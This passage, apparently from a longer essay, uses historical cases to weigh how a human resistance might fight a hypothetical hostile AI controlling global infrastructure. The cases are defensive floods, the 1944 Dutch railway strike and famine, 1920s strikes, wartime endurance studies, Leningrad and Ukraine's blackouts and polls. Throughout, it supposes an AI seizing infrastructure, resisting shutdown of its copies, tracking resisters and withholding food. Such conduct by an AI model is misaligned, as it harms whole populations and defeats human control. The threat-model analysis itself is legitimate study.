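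How long the damage lasts may matter more than anything else. The 1948 figure for deaths from the Yellow River flood, spread evenly over the nearly nine years until engineers returned the river to its old course, comes to about ten deaths per 100,000 people a week. That is close to the rate that Kishore and colleagues' survey implies for Puerto Rico after the hurricane. The worst months were far worse than this average, but a weekly toll that a society could bear for a season can kill one person in 20 over nine years if nobody repairs the damage. The Chinese government couldn't repair the dikes while the front line ran along the water, and in the end it needed help from the United Nations. A resistance would have the same trouble repairing a grid while it was fighting, and it might have no outside help.

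In every successful case, the enemy could also withdraw to its own territory. The Spanish lifted their siege, the French left Holland, Napoleon marched back west, and in 2022 the Russian army withdrew from around Kyiv to Belarus and Russia. Each commander could decide that the prize no longer justified the losses, and the defenders only had to hasten that decision. A hostile AI that ran the world's infrastructure would have nowhere to withdraw to. It might bargain, or give up control of some services, if it expected to lose more by holding on. Otherwise, the resistance would have to shut down every copy of it, a more complete defeat than the defenders in these cases had to inflict by flood or fire.

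### Why the remembered cases may mislead

After Russia was accused of destroying a Ukrainian dam in June 2023, an article in Fortune (2023) called defensive flooding an effective technique. It cited the Irpin, the Yellow River, the Dnieper dam, and floods that Dutch rebels caused between 1584 and 1586. The Yellow River and Dnieper floods killed very large numbers of the defenders' own people for a disputed gain. The Dutch rebels were trying to save Antwerp, which surrendered to Spain in August 1585 anyway. Some of the land they flooded, at Saeftinghe near the modern Belgian border, is still a salt marsh.

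A fairer test would examine the outcome of every deliberate flood in one region. *Flooding in river mouths*, by the historical geographer Adriaan de Kraker, comes close to this for the south-western Netherlands. It sorts floods there from 1500 to 2000 into those caused by storms and those caused by war. Combatants deliberately caused 11 of the 32 major floods, according to Eos' *Floods Fail in War, Win as Weapon Against Sea Level Rise*, and the tactic often did more harm than good to the side that used it. In an account from the European Geosciences Union, de Kraker calls it "a highly risky tactic" that can succeed only with a backup plan and fast repairs. He searched for records of such plans and found hardly any. Eleven floods in one river delta are a small sample, but they were not selected for their success.

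Successes are also better recorded than failures. Leiden still celebrates its relief every 3 October with herring and white bread. The Nationalists blamed Japan for the Yellow River flood until after 1945, and the Soviet government released no death toll for the Dnieper dam. Even in 2022, CEOBS notes, Ukraine's Prosecutor General's office attributed the damage at the Irpin to Russian aggression. A government that has drowned its own citizens has reason not to count them, so records of the harm from failures are probably less complete than accounts of the successes.

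The bias can also run the other way. Historians write books about a flood that killed hundreds of thousands, but few people study a bridge that was rebuilt a year after a retreating army blew it up. By April 2022 the fighting in Ukraine had destroyed more than 300 bridges, according to The Irish Times. Ukrainian troops blew up many of them, and some of those demolitions probably saved lives and did little harm. If historians could count every small demolition, the average result would look better than the results of the floods de Kraker studied. But that average would be a poor guide to the effects of cutting off a whole population's water and power, which resembles the Yellow River flood far more than the loss of a bridge. Commanders who considered a flood and decided against it hardly appear in the record, so nobody can compare how their towns fared.

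## Strikes that stopped shared services: the Dutch railways and other cases

A railway on strike can in principle run again the next morning, while flooded farmland can stay useless for years, so strikes look like the least harmful way to deny an opponent a service that the public also uses. The closest precedent is the Dutch railway strike of September 1944, which the Dutch government in exile called. The strikers expected to be out for a few weeks at most, but they stayed out for almost eight months, during a famine that killed about 20,000 people.

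### The call from London

On 17 September 1944 Allied paratroopers landed near Arnhem, in the German-occupied Netherlands, to seize bridges over the Rhine. Allied headquarters wanted Dutch trains to stop so that the Germans could not bring up troops.

Fock (1955), who had run the exiled government's intelligence office in London, described how the decision was made. Headquarters had planned the strike since early September but forbade the Dutch officers who knew about it to tell their ministers. On the day itself, Fock reached the prime minister, Pieter Gerbrandy, around noon, and Gerbrandy agreed at once. The war minister doubted that a strike was necessary, but gave in after the BBC announced the landings and Fock told him that the Allies would call the strike themselves if the Dutch refused. The minister responsible for transport learned of it afterwards. Several people in the occupied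 country had warned London against a strike that month. Fock's account of the day doesn't record anyone mentioning food.

The call to strike went out by radio at a quarter to six. It said the government had acted "following ample consideration", which the Railway Museum's *The railway strike* says was not at all the case. The call set no end date, exempted no trains, and left the railway workers to decide how to carry it out. More than 30,000 of them stopped work, and many went into hiding.

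### Threats, then an embargo on food

Until then, about 60 percent of the country's coal and a similar share of perishable goods such as potatoes had travelled by rail, according to the historian Ingrid de Zwarte's *Prevenir los disturbios y las enfermedades* (2021), a study of German food policy during the famine. The strike came in September, when the new potato harvest should have refilled the stores, and the occupied area had only enough food for a few weeks of rations. The western provinces had 4.3 million people, 2.6 million of them in large urban areas, and much of their food now had to come from farms in the north-east.

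The Germans gave the strikers a week to return. After that they would seize the strikers' families, or burn their houses if the families had fled. They also threatened to cut off all food to the western cities, and a press agency they controlled warned of a "self-imposed famine".

On 22 September a German official put the threat to the two senior Dutch civil servants in charge of food, Hans Max Hirschfeld and Stephanus Louwes, and told them to end the strike. Both had stayed in office throughout the occupation and had often compromised with the Germans, but this time they refused. They argued that Allied bombing had damaged the railways so badly that trains could hardly have run anyway, and that since the Allies had called the strike, the Allies should end it. They also said they would lose all authority if they called it off. This concern was practical as well as patriotic, because they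 needed farmers and skippers to obey them for rationing to work.

Five days later Arthur Seyss-Inquart, the Nazi governor, banned all food shipments from the north-east to the west. The German army seized boats, fuel and food, and wrecked port installations in Amsterdam and Rotterdam. According to Anne Frank House's *Hunger winter*, the Germans had no trouble supplying themselves because they had their own trains.

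### Why nobody ended the strike

The last Allied troops withdrew from Arnhem on 25 September, so the strike had lost its original purpose after eight days. The exiled ministers discussed the strike that week. The transport minister leaned towards ending it, but the war minister said the decision belonged to Allied headquarters. Headquarters replied that the strike could end in the west of the country but had to continue east of a line through Arnhem and Apeldoorn.

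The Dutch ministers rejected a partial return to work. De Zwarte reports that they thought it almost impossible because it would expose railway workers to German revenge. Seyss-Inquart had said he would not pursue the strikers, but on 1 October the German commander ordered a raid on the town of Putten after an attack on German soldiers. The Germans deported 601 of its men to a concentration camp, and only 49 survived. The next day London told the railway workers to stay on strike. It isn't clear how much food a partly reopened network would have moved, since the farms with food to spare were probably outside the area it would have served.

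Gerbrandy defended the decision in a broadcast that October. According to the Wikimedia Commons summary of *Radio Oranje 6-okt.-1944 Minister-president Gerbrandy over de betekenis van de spoorwegstaking*, he acknowledged that the large cities faced famine if liberation took much longer. The Germans had offered to improve the coal supply if the strike ended, but Gerbrandy said they would punish the staff and use the trains for ammunition, and that the Allies would then have to bomb the railways.

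The railway workers could have gone back on any morning, but they would have had to trust the Germans' promise, and they had identified themselves as resisters by walking out. People who struck against a hostile AI would face a worse version of this problem if it kept records of everyone who had stopped work.

### How the embargo ended

Seyss-Inquart relaxed the embargo on 16 October and lifted it on 8 November, while the strike was still on. De Zwarte attributes this mainly to the German military commander, Friedrich Christiansen, who feared that starvation in the cities would cause riots and epidemics behind the front. Seyss-Inquart later claimed that he had meant the embargo only as a temporary measure to break the strike.

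The German occupiers had their own reasons to feed people, since their soldiers lived among the population and could catch diseases such as typhus. A hostile AI would not face that risk, and hungry crowds would matter to it only if they could reach something it needed, so it might cut off food for longer than the Germans did.

Distrust also did harm after the embargo eased. The Germans released about 7,000 forced labourers to dig potatoes in the north-east and asked for more volunteers. On 19 October the government in London warned by radio that the campaign was a trick to obtain forced labour and break the strike. After that, hardly anyone offered to help, and two-thirds of those who had signed up withdrew. Some resistance groups later admitted they might have misjudged the campaign. But the suspicion was reasonable, because three weeks later the German army rounded up 52,000 men in Rotterdam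 and Schiedam and sent nearly all of them to Germany. Skippers went into hiding, which left fewer people to bring food by boat.

### How the strikers lived

In February 1944 the railway's managers set aside a month's pay for each employee in case of an invasion. The strike lasted eight months, and the National Support Fund, a secret bank for the resistance, paid most of the rest. With London's knowledge, the fund's organisers swapped forged securities for 51 million guilders' worth of real treasury bonds, then turned the bonds into cash for railway workers and others in hiding.

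Hundreds of couriers, mostly women, delivered wages and ration coupons by bicycle. Some of their records listed strikers' names and addresses and would have been disastrous in German hands. In Amsterdam, the railway's managers and a group of communist railwaymen quarrelled over who should hand out the money.

Many strikers ended up safer than they had feared. The Railway Museum says the Germans concentrated on fighting the war rather than hunting strikers, although they burned some families' homes. A newspaper reported in 1948 that about a thousand families who had suffered reprisals were still waiting for compensation. Strikers also got coupons and, in some places, extra food through the resistance, while other city dwellers had no such network. This support helps explain how the strike lasted so long, but it also partly protected the people who could end the strike from its effects.

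### The Hunger Winter

By the end of November official rations in the west had dropped below 750 calories a day. They fell to about 500 in January and to less than 370 just before the German surrender in May, de Zwarte explains in her 2020 book *The Hunger Winter*. People added what they could from the black market, soup kitchens and long trips to farms.

The authorities had also cut off electricity and gas to households in October and November to save fuel for vital services. The famine is therefore the closest case to a measured long outage in cold cities, although homes in 1944 relied on electricity far less than they do now.

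Estimates of the deaths differ less than they first seem to. *Victims of the Hunger Winter (“Hongerwinter”) (in numbers)*, from the Dutch war studies institute NIOD, compares several. The historian Loe de Jong counted more than 22,000 direct and indirect victims in the west, and de Zwarte reached the same conclusion in 2019. Gerard Trienekens estimated 16,000 excess deaths, plus a small number in rural areas, but counted only the first half of 1945. About half of those people died of hunger or cold, and Trienekens thought hunger was also the main cause of the other deaths. According to *Infant and child mortality in the Netherlands 1935–47* (2023), the most detailed work on death records found 23,000 excess deaths in the six largest western cities between September 1944 and July 1945.

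Ekamper, Bijwaard and colleagues (2019) report in *Sterfte door hongerwinter en oorlog* that doctors recorded hunger as the cause of only 8,305 deaths in the Netherlands in 1944 and 1945. As in the blackouts, most victims had another recorded cause of death, and nearly 19,000 deaths from those years have no known cause. People over 70 were the most vulnerable, followed by infants, and deaths peaked in March 1945. Ekamper and colleagues also found that the fighting killed at least as many civilians as the famine. Of nearly 56,000 excess deaths between September 1944 and May 1945, 38 percent were in the famine cities and 42 percent were outside the west.

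If all 22,000 famine deaths were among the 2.6 million city dwellers, the rate was about 26 per 100,000 people for each week of the strike. That is more than twice the highest central estimate for any measured blackout, and the death rate would have been higher without outside help. Red Cross ships brought about 14,000 tonnes of food between February and April, and Allied bombers dropped more from 29 April. Between a third and a half of city schoolchildren got extra meals from school kitchens. Relief groups also moved more than 40,000 children to foster families in the north-east.

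### How much of the famine the strike caused

German posters blamed the strikers for the shortages of coal, gas, food, electricity and water. The Railway Museum says the posters failed to break support for the strike, and that the shortages were really caused by an unlucky coincidence of the shipping ban and the frozen rivers. However, the Germans imposed the ban because of the strike, so this was only partly a coincidence.

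According to Wals (2021), in *Ingrid de Zwarte*, a review of her book, researchers in the first decades after the war mainly blamed the occupier for the famine, and Dutch historians later shifted their attention to the government in London. Some of them argued that London had worsened the hunger by keeping the strike going for little or no gain. De Zwarte thinks that no single cause can explain the famine. In *Causes of the Famine* (2020), a chapter of the book, she argues that disputes within each side shaped the famine more than the conflict between the two sides.

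Several causes of the famine did not depend on the strike. By late September the front line separated the west from three food-producing provinces and from the country's only coal mines, in Limburg. The fuel shortage and the frost would still have come, and the German army would probably have seized boats and lorries anyway. The embargo, however, was a reprisal for the strike, and it deprived the west of six weeks of shipping at harvest time. De Zwarte notes that there was no full famine yet when the embargo ended. The embargo alone therefore did not starve the cities, but it left them with less food in store for the winter.

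How much food the trains would have carried without the strike is harder to estimate. Hirschfeld and Louwes thought they would have carried very little, and Allied aircraft had attacked 20 trains on 5 September alone. But the Germans ran a fixed timetable with their own crews from 1 November, so trains could move. Between 30 October and 14 December, 1,931 wagons took more than 28,000 tonnes of potatoes to western Germany, and almost 50,000 tonnes followed in January and February. A Dutch shipping company set up in December to feed the west delivered around 136,000 tonnes of potatoes in 25 weeks. The potatoes sent to Germany would have supplied another 14 weeks of deliveries at that rate. This suggests that German seizures were a larger cause of the food shortage than the posters indicated, and that working Dutch trains might have carried more food out of the country.

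The strike probably did most harm during the frost, from 23 December to 30 January. Boats had replaced the trains until then, but most waterways froze, and by the last week of January almost no food was arriving in the west. Dutch train crews might have kept some potatoes moving if the Germans had let them. A fair guess is that the strike caused a substantial part of the 22,000 deaths, but nobody can calculate the share. It could be close to zero if bombing and confiscation would have stopped the food trains anyway.

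### What the strike achieved

The Railway Museum calls the strike's military effect minimal. German trains ran erratically for the first few weeks, but the strike hardly hindered them after that. It did help morale, and people came to see it as a symbol of Dutch endurance.

People at the time often rated the strike's value much higher. Gerbrandy told listeners in October that it had been of great value to the war. The Auckland Star's *Resistance* (1944) carried the claim that Dutch railwaymen had "effectively contributed towards the success of the Allies in the Maas battle", though with severe consequences. Both statements were made during the war, while the strikers still needed encouragement. They could be right about the early weeks, when a delay of even a day or two might have mattered to troops on the Maas, but neither gives figures.

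The modern verdict also rests on little recent research. In *Beladen transport*, a preliminary study commissioned by the railway, Savenije and Vastenhout (2022) say that no thorough academic work on the company's role in the war has appeared since 1960. They also say that the strike became the basis of a flattering post-war story, which said little about the Jews, Roma and others whom the railway had carried towards the camps on German orders. Fock recalls that people suggested a strike to the government in London in 1943, partly because of those deportations, but that it never encouraged the idea. A strike then might have hurt the Germans more, because they had less reason to keep spare crews in the Netherlands, but it would have started before the Allies were near enough to shorten it.

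### Berlin, March 1920

A generation earlier, a strike in Berlin defeated a coup within days. On 13 March 1920 soldiers of a naval brigade marched into the city and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, as chancellor. The elected government fled, and the trade unions called a general strike that spread to perhaps 12 million workers. Berlin lost its trams, gas, electric light and much of its running water, and people queued at hand pumps in the street.

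Kapp gave up on 17 March. Because of the strike, he could do almost nothing with a capital that had no transport, newspapers or power, and his people had no staff of their own who could run a city. Senior civil servants also refused to work for him, the central bank would not release money, and much of the army stayed out of the conflict.

Local strike committees commonly exempted hospitals and food supplies. Nobody seems to have counted deaths from the loss of utilities, but there may have been few after only a few days without them. The strike was harder to end than to start. The unions stayed out for several more days to win concessions, and armed workers in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial district, fought on. The army killed more than 1,000 people when it put down their uprising in April.

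### Ireland, May to December 1920

Irish railwaymen tried something closer to a selective shutdown. During the war of independence against Britain, dockers and railwaymen in Dublin refused to handle military supplies, and the railwaymen soon refused to move armed soldiers or police as well. If soldiers boarded a train, the crew would not drive it until the soldiers got off. Other passengers and ordinary freight could still travel, so for months most people kept their food supply while the army lost much of its use of the railway.

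The companies dismissed more than a thousand men who refused, and a public appeal raised over £100,000 to support them. The army turned to lorries, which were slower and easier to ambush. But the dismissals left fewer crews, and some lines ran fewer trains or none. By the end of the year the British government was threatening to let the whole network close. Union leaders called off the refusal in December, partly because a general shutdown would have harmed the public's food supply and jobs more than it harmed the army.

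The railwaymen had designed their exemption well, but it depended on Britain's restraint. Britain could close the railway to everyone, and the Irish public would then have lost its trains. A hostile AI that lost its own supplies could likewise shut down a service it shared with people.

### The Ruhr, 1923

In January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr because Germany had fallen behind on reparations, mostly in coal. The German government told officials, miners and railwaymen not to cooperate, and paid the wages of those who stopped work. Coal deliveries to France collapsed at first.

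The occupiers brought in their own railway staff and seized coal already at the pits. They expelled well over 100,000 people, many of them railwaymen and their families, and cut the district off from the rest of Germany with a customs line. Food ran short, and relief groups sent many children to families elsewhere in the country. By late summer France was getting more coal again.

Germany paid for the resistance by printing money, while it lost the taxes and coal that the Ruhr normally supplied. Inflation was already severe in January, when a dollar cost about 18,000 marks on average. By late September, when a new chancellor, Gustav Stresemann, called off the resistance, a dollar cost more than 100 million. Printing money had spread the cost from the Ruhr to everyone in Germany with savings or a wage. But the campaign also strained France. An international settlement eased Germany's payments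 in 1924 and the troops left in 1925, so the campaign was not a complete failure.

### Time, exemptions, money and replacements

| Case | Length | Food and hospitals | Who supported the strikers | Could the opponent do without them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, 1920 | Under two weeks, with Kapp gone after five days | Often exempt | Mostly nobody, as it was short | No |
| Ireland, 1920 | Seven months | Civilian trains exempt | Public appeal | Partly, by using roads |
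| Ruhr, 1923 | Eight months | Food came in, but not enough | German government, with printed money | Increasingly |
| Netherlands, 1944–45 | Almost eight months | No exemption for food trains | Secret fund backed by London | Yes, within weeks |

Outside money supported strikers in the Ruhr and the Netherlands well after their opponents had found ways to manage without them. A strike fund normally helps because it lets workers outlast an employer who is losing income. When the opponent has already replaced the workers, the fund mostly prolongs the public's loss. In Berlin almost nobody needed strike pay, because Kapp depended on the strikers from the first day. Whether a strike fund would help against a hostile AI would depend on how much human labour the AI still used.

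Exemptions matter more as a strike gets longer. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, treats a service as essential if interrupting it would endanger people's life, safety or health. Governments may restrict strikes in these services, which include hospitals, water and electricity. Railways normally do not count, but the agency accepts that a strike in almost any service can become dangerous if it lasts long enough. A week without trains in September would have been a nuisance to the Dutch, but by January the railway strike was contributing to starvation.

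An exemption also has to suit the way the service works. Irish crews could refuse to carry soldiers and still carry farmers, but workers who switch off a shared power line cut off everyone who uses it. Food trains are in between, because the Dutch crews could have offered to carry only potatoes, but the Germans would have decided where the potatoes went.

### Who decides when the service restarts

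Berlin had its power and trams back within days of the settlement, because nobody had to rebuild anything. A resistance movement could therefore use a short strike to test whether a stoppage hurts its opponent before committing to a longer one.

But a strike leaves the equipment intact, so the opponent can use or destroy it. The Germans took Dutch locomotives and ran them with their own crews. As they retreated, they wrecked what they could not keep. Mulder, Veenendaal and Barnouw print a photograph of the Arnhem rail yard at the liberation, showing points and rails that German troops had deliberately destroyed.

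Ending the strike in October would have given Seyss-Inquart a reason to lift the embargo, but it would not have returned the boats his troops had taken or repaired the quays. Each week also made it more dangerous for the strikers to return to work and harder for them to abandon the effort they had already made. Fewer people might have died if London's call to strike had expired when the battle for Arnhem ended, or had exempted food trains from the start. The Germans could still have refused to let food through, but they would have had to stop the trains themselves, and their posters would have been harder to believe.

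## Wartime records and polls: how much deprivation populations have borne

German posters that blamed the railway strikers for the hunger of 1944 and 1945 did not turn the Dutch against the strike, even though thousands of people were starving. Other populations have endured much heavier losses in war. Hardship at home alone has seldom made a government surrender, and there is no set death toll at which people give up. But nearly all of this evidence concerns harm that an enemy caused, and a resistance that cut off its own people's power and water could not count on the same patience.

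### Ability to harm and willingness to suffer

In *War power and the willingness to suffer*, the political scientist Rosen (1972) divided a country's power in war into its strength, or its ability to harm the other side, and the loss it will bear before giving up its aim. A weak side can win if it is willing to suffer much more than a strong one.

Suppose each side *i* suffers losses at a rate of *h*ᵢ a month and gives up when the total reaches *T*ᵢ. It then lasts *T*ᵢ/*h*ᵢ months, and side 1 outlasts side 2 if

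*T*₁ / *h*₁ > *T*₂ / *h*₂.

Sabotaging infrastructure that both sides use raises both *h*₁ and *h*₂. If it doubles a hostile AI's losses but triples the population's, the resistance becomes more likely to give up first. This is a simplification, because *T* changes during a war as people get used to some hardships and tire of others.

Endurance also matters less to who wins a war than the Vietnam War made it seem. *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam* (Mueller, 1980) reports that Rosen studied 40 international wars and found that a side that was stronger but less willing to suffer still had about a 60 percent chance of winning.

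Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, explained that when the weaker side wins, it does so by wearing down the stronger side's political support for the war. Insurgents in Algeria and Vietnam had to win this way because they could not invade France or the United States. France destroyed the rebels' network in Algiers but gave up Algeria within four years, because French people were tired of the sacrifices the war required. A hostile AI would have no voters or conscripts' parents to tire of a war, so a resistance might not be able to win this way. An AI facing permanent shutdown would also have nowhere to withdraw to, so it might have as much at stake as the people fighting it.

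Knowing how much the AI could bear might not shorten the conflict. In *The Power to Hurt*, Slantchev (2003) built a mathematical model in which two states fight a costly war even though they know everything about each other and would both be better off settling early.

### The search for a breaking point in Vietnam

American leaders in 1965 expected North Vietnam to stop fighting in the south once it had lost enough soldiers, and Mueller asked whether that was foolish. The official American count of Communist battle deaths from 1965 to 1974 was 950,765, but officers had good reasons to inflate it. Mueller reduced it to between 500,000 and 600,000, close to the half-million that the North Vietnamese general Vo Nguyen Giap admitted to in 1969. That was 2.5 to 3 percent of a population Mueller put at 20 million, counting North Vietnam's 16 million people and a share of the southerners.

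He then compared this figure with a catalogue of 100 international wars since 1816. Hardly any of the hundreds of countries that fought in them lost even 2 percent of their population in battle.

| Country and war | Battle deaths as a share of prewar population | How its war ended |
|---|---|---|
| China and North Korea, Korean War | Under 0.2% | Accepted roughly the prewar border |
| Japan, Second World War | 1.4% | Surrendered before an invasion |
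| Vietnamese Communists | 2.5–3% | Won |
| Germany, First World War | 2.7% | Asked for an armistice |
| Bolivia, Chaco War of 1932–35 | 3.2% | Lost |
| France, First World War | 3.3% | Won |
| Germany, Second World War | 4.4% | Fought until the Allies overran it |
| Soviet Union, Second World War | 4.4% | Won |
| Paraguay, Chaco War | 5.6% | Won |

The Vietnamese figure depends on which population Mueller uses. Counting all 30 million people in both Vietnams lowers it to 2 percent or less, and counting only the north raises it to between 3 and 4 percent. Whichever figure is used, the table gives no threshold that a resistance could plan around, because Japan and Germany stopped fighting at very different levels of loss, and Paraguay won after losing four times as large a share of its population as Japan.

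Mueller concluded that the Americans had made a reasonable mistake. He thought North Vietnam's breaking point might have been 4 or 5 percent, or close to extermination. In a reply printed after the article, Richard Betts of the Brookings Institution argued that Mueller had undervalued what a united Vietnam meant to its leaders. Betts said they preferred endless war to defeat, while the American public eventually came to prefer defeat. If Betts is right, the losses people would tolerate in fighting a hostile AI would depend mainly on what they expected it to do to them.

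A loss of 3 percent is 3,000 deaths per 100,000 people. Researchers estimated that Puerto Rico had roughly 5 to 11 deaths per 100,000 a week after its hurricane. At those rates, a population would take five to 12 years to lose 3 percent. A famine could kill that many in weeks. But soldiers' deaths may be a poor guide to either case. Governments train soldiers, expect some of them to die and honour them afterwards, whereas sabotage would mostly kill the old, the sick and the very young.

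If civilian deaths are included, a society can survive a much larger loss than any in the table. The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the Second World War, nearly one in seven, and kept fighting.

### Morale and work under bombing

After the war, American investigators questioned thousands of Germans about life under Allied bombing. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) estimates that the raids killed about 300,000 civilians, made 7.5 million homeless and destroyed or badly damaged a fifth of all homes. About 20 million people lost water, gas or electricity, many of them for long periods.

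Bombing made people fearful, apathetic and distrustful of their leaders, especially in bombed towns. The loss of public services lowered morale, and the investigators thought that losing transport lowered it most. About three-quarters of the Germans they interviewed said they had considered the war lost by the beginning of 1944. Germany fought on for another 16 months, and the survey found that people kept working efficiently as long as they had the means to do so.

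Civilians had little choice, because the police arrested people who spoke openly of defeat, and food came through ration cards. The encyclopedia entry *Strategic Bombing Survey (Europe)* quotes an account of waiters and bank clerks who looked for jobs in war plants after their workplaces burned down, because workers there got ration cards. Raids meant to stop war production may therefore have supplied it with more workers.

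The Germans interviewed had reason to say they had given up on Hitler early, because they were talking to officials of the army that had just defeated them. Their memories could also have changed after the defeat. But their work record does not depend on the interviews, and German arms production rose until the middle of 1944.

In Japan, the survey found that about 64 percent of people had felt personally unable to go on at some point before the surrender. Most of them blamed air raids, and about a quarter blamed shortages of food and other supplies. Their exhaustion had only a limited effect on the cabinet, which was still divided over surrender after two atomic bombs and a Soviet attack.

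### Whether punishing civilians forces surrender

In his 1996 book *Bombing to Win*, the political scientist Robert Pape examined air campaigns from the First World War to the 1991 Gulf War. He distinguished punishment, which hurts civilians until their government gives in, from denial, which ruins the government's chances of winning on the battlefield. He found that denial sometimes worked but punishment rarely did. Modern states will accept heavy civilian losses for an aim they consider vital, and people who have lost their homes usually put their energy into finding food and shelter rather than rebelling. Pape thought Japan surrendered because the blockade and the Soviet attack had made its plan to defend the home islands hopeless.

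Critics replied that the same raids often do both kinds of harm, so nobody can say which kind worked. Japan surrendered after the firebombing of its cities, a blockade, two atomic bombs and the Soviet attack, and historians still argue over how much each contributed. During the Kosovo war, NATO bombed Serbia's electricity grid in May 1999, and the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, accepted NATO's terms in June. Stephen Hosmer, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, argued that Milošević gave in because he feared much worse bombing and the public unrest it might cause. Others think the loss of Russian support or the threat of a ground invasion mattered more.

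Counting campaigns also leaves out governments that surrendered before a campaign got going. The Dutch army surrendered in May 1940 after German aircraft destroyed the centre of Rotterdam and Germany threatened to do the same to Utrecht. Still, when the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter tested Pape's argument statistically in 2001, they too found that military weakness made a government more likely to give in, but civilian vulnerability did not.

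If Pape is right, an AI probably could not easily force a population to give in by making it suffer. But a resistance might not be able to inflict the same suffering safely. The governments he studied had police forces and ration offices, and could ignore an unhappy public for years, while a resistance relies mostly on people who help it voluntarily.

### Leningrad

German and Finnish forces cut Leningrad off in September 1941, with about 2.5 million people in the city. By late November, office workers, children and other dependants received 125 grams of bread a day, much of it bulked out with substitutes. Most homes had no electricity or heating. The trams stopped, the water pipes froze, and people carried water home from holes in the river ice.

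About 100,000 people died in besieged Leningrad in each of the first two months of 1942. That is roughly 1,000 deaths per 100,000 people a week, or 90 times the highest central estimate for any measured blackout. The Soviet authorities reported 632,000 deaths for the whole siege, a quarter of the people trapped. Most historians now think at least 800,000 died, about a third.

The city did not surrender, but its people might not have accepted these losses freely, because the party and the secret police decided whether to hold out and arrested people who complained too openly. Surrender would probably not have saved anyone either, since Hitler had ordered his generals to refuse it. More than half a million people left across frozen Lake Ladoga that winter, which saved many of them and left fewer for the city to feed. By April 1942 some trams were running again. Leningrad therefore shows that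 a city's administration can survive a death toll that would seem to make administration impossible, provided some food still comes in from outside.

### Ukraine's power and heat since 2022

Ukraine provides the best current evidence because it is a modern country with cold winters that has lost much of its electricity while pollsters could still work there. Russia began systematically attacking power stations and substations in October 2022. On 23 November, missile strikes disconnected all the nuclear plants under Ukrainian control and blacked out most of the country for hours. The International Energy Agency estimates that Russia occupied, destroyed or damaged about half of Ukraine's generating capacity over 2022 and 2023.

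The winter of 2023–24 was easier, but heavy attacks the following spring and summer took out about nine more gigawatts of generating capacity. By mid-2024 Ukraine had lost more than two-thirds of its prewar capacity. Mild weather helped people through the next winter.

The winter of 2025–26 was much colder. An attack on 9 January 2026 left about half of Kyiv's apartment blocks, nearly 6,000 buildings, without heating, and temperatures later fell below −15°C. Crews reconnected most of the blocks within days, but new attacks cut many of them off again. The mayor, Vitali Klitschko, urged residents to leave if they had somewhere warmer to go, and estimated that 600,000 left that month.

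Nobody appears to have published a reliable estimate of how many civilians died because they lost power or heat. United Nations monitors in Ukraine counted more than 2,500 people killed by weapons in 2025, but they don't count people who die of illnesses such as pneumonia in unheated homes. Ukraine registers nearly half a million deaths a year, and since millions of people have left, nobody knows exactly how many deaths to expect. Several thousand extra deaths over a winter could easily go unnoticed, although deaths on the scale of Leningrad could not.

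Ukraine has also never had a long outage across the whole country. Grid operators usually rotate the cuts, so a household might lose power for eight or 16 hours and then get it back. Three nuclear plants provide over half of the electricity, neighbouring countries sell Ukraine more, and foreign donors send generators and transformers. People can warm up and charge their phones in public shelters. A resistance at war with an AI that ran all of a continent's services would have few of these advantages.

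### How long Ukrainians say they will endure

Since 2022 the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) has regularly asked Ukrainians, "How much longer are you ready to endure the war?" Respondents can choose a few months, half a year, a year or "as long as necessary". Interviewers phone people in government-controlled areas. Espreso, a Ukrainian news site, reports that 1,011 adults answered in the May and June 2025 wave, and other recent waves were about the same size.

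For over two years, more than seven in ten Ukrainians polled said they would endure the war "as long as necessary", according to Censor.NET's *How long Ukrainians are willing to endure the war*, and the share then fell by almost 20 points in ten months. Ukrainska Pravda's *Number of people ready to endure war* (2025) reports a partial recovery. The share dropped again in the spring of 2026, and The Public's *Ukrainians expect the war to continue for another year* reports a further decline that April. It was higher by September, according to Pervak's report for Radio Svoboda, *62% готові терпіти війну стільки, скільки буде необхідно*. The two most recent results in the table are from *Opinions and views of Ukrainians on issues of war and peace* by KIIS's director, Grushetskyi (2026), and the January figure is from another of his releases, *Ukraine's actions in the event of Russian attempts*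 (2026).

| When KIIS asked | Ready to endure "as long as necessary" | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to May 2024 | 71–73% | Censor.NET |
| October 2024 | 63% | Censor.NET |
| March 2025 | 54% | Censor.NET |
| May–June 2025 | 60% | Ukrainska Pravda |
| January 2026 | 65% | Grushetskyi |
| Early March 2026 | 54% | The Public |
| September 2026 | 62% | Pervak |
| October 2026 | 62–63% | Grushetskyi |
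| 21 November–2 December 2026 | 55% | Grushetskyi |

Ukrainians' willingness to endure was not lowest when the cold was worst. In January 2026, with much of Kyiv freezing, 65 percent of Ukrainians and 72 percent of people in Kyiv said they were ready to endure as long as necessary. The low came in March and April, when the weather was improving. Politics may explain part of the change, since the March 2025 low came just as the United States briefly stopped its military aid. People may also hold on through a crisis and tire afterwards.

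The latest fall, of seven or eight points, is probably real. Each poll has a margin of error of about four points, so the margin for the difference between two polls is nearly six, which is smaller than the fall. But most of the people who left the "as long as necessary" group seem to have become unsure. The undecided share rose from 11–13 percent to 18 percent, while the share who would endure only months rose from 21 percent to 24 percent. Grushetskyi suggests attacks on civilians, political events, and the start of winter with its power cuts as possible causes.

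In August and September 2026, KIIS also asked 1,003 people directly about losing services in the coming winter. Ukraine could keep fighting even if "some people" had to do without power, heat or sewage services "for a time", or it could accept any Russian demand in order to keep the services on, even if that looked like defeat. Grushetskyi reports that 77 percent chose to keep fighting and 12 percent chose to accept the demands. In October 2022, 86 percent had wanted to keep fighting despite the shelling, but the alternative in that question was negotiation with concessions, so the two results don't reliably show a trend.

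The wording makes resistance easier to choose. Respondents could take "some people" to mean others, "for a time" sounds short, and the question doesn't mention deaths. Among people who trusted President Zelenskyy, 89 percent chose resistance, compared with 65 percent of those who didn't trust him. Resistance leaders who had to stay anonymous might find it hard to build such trust.

Tolerance also depends on what people would get by giving up. In the most recent poll, KIIS read each respondent one of three versions of a deal in which Ukraine would hand the rest of the Donbas region to Russia. When the deal came with unspecified Western security guarantees, 61 percent called it completely unacceptable. The share was 75 percent when the guarantees were weak and came only after the withdrawal, and 51 percent when Western troops would arrive first, with a duty to fight off any new attack. Fewer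 than 360 people heard each version, so the figures are rough, but the gap between the last two is far too large to be chance. A believable promise of heat and safety from a hostile AI might do more to reduce people's willingness to suffer than another month of blackouts would.

### What the polls miss

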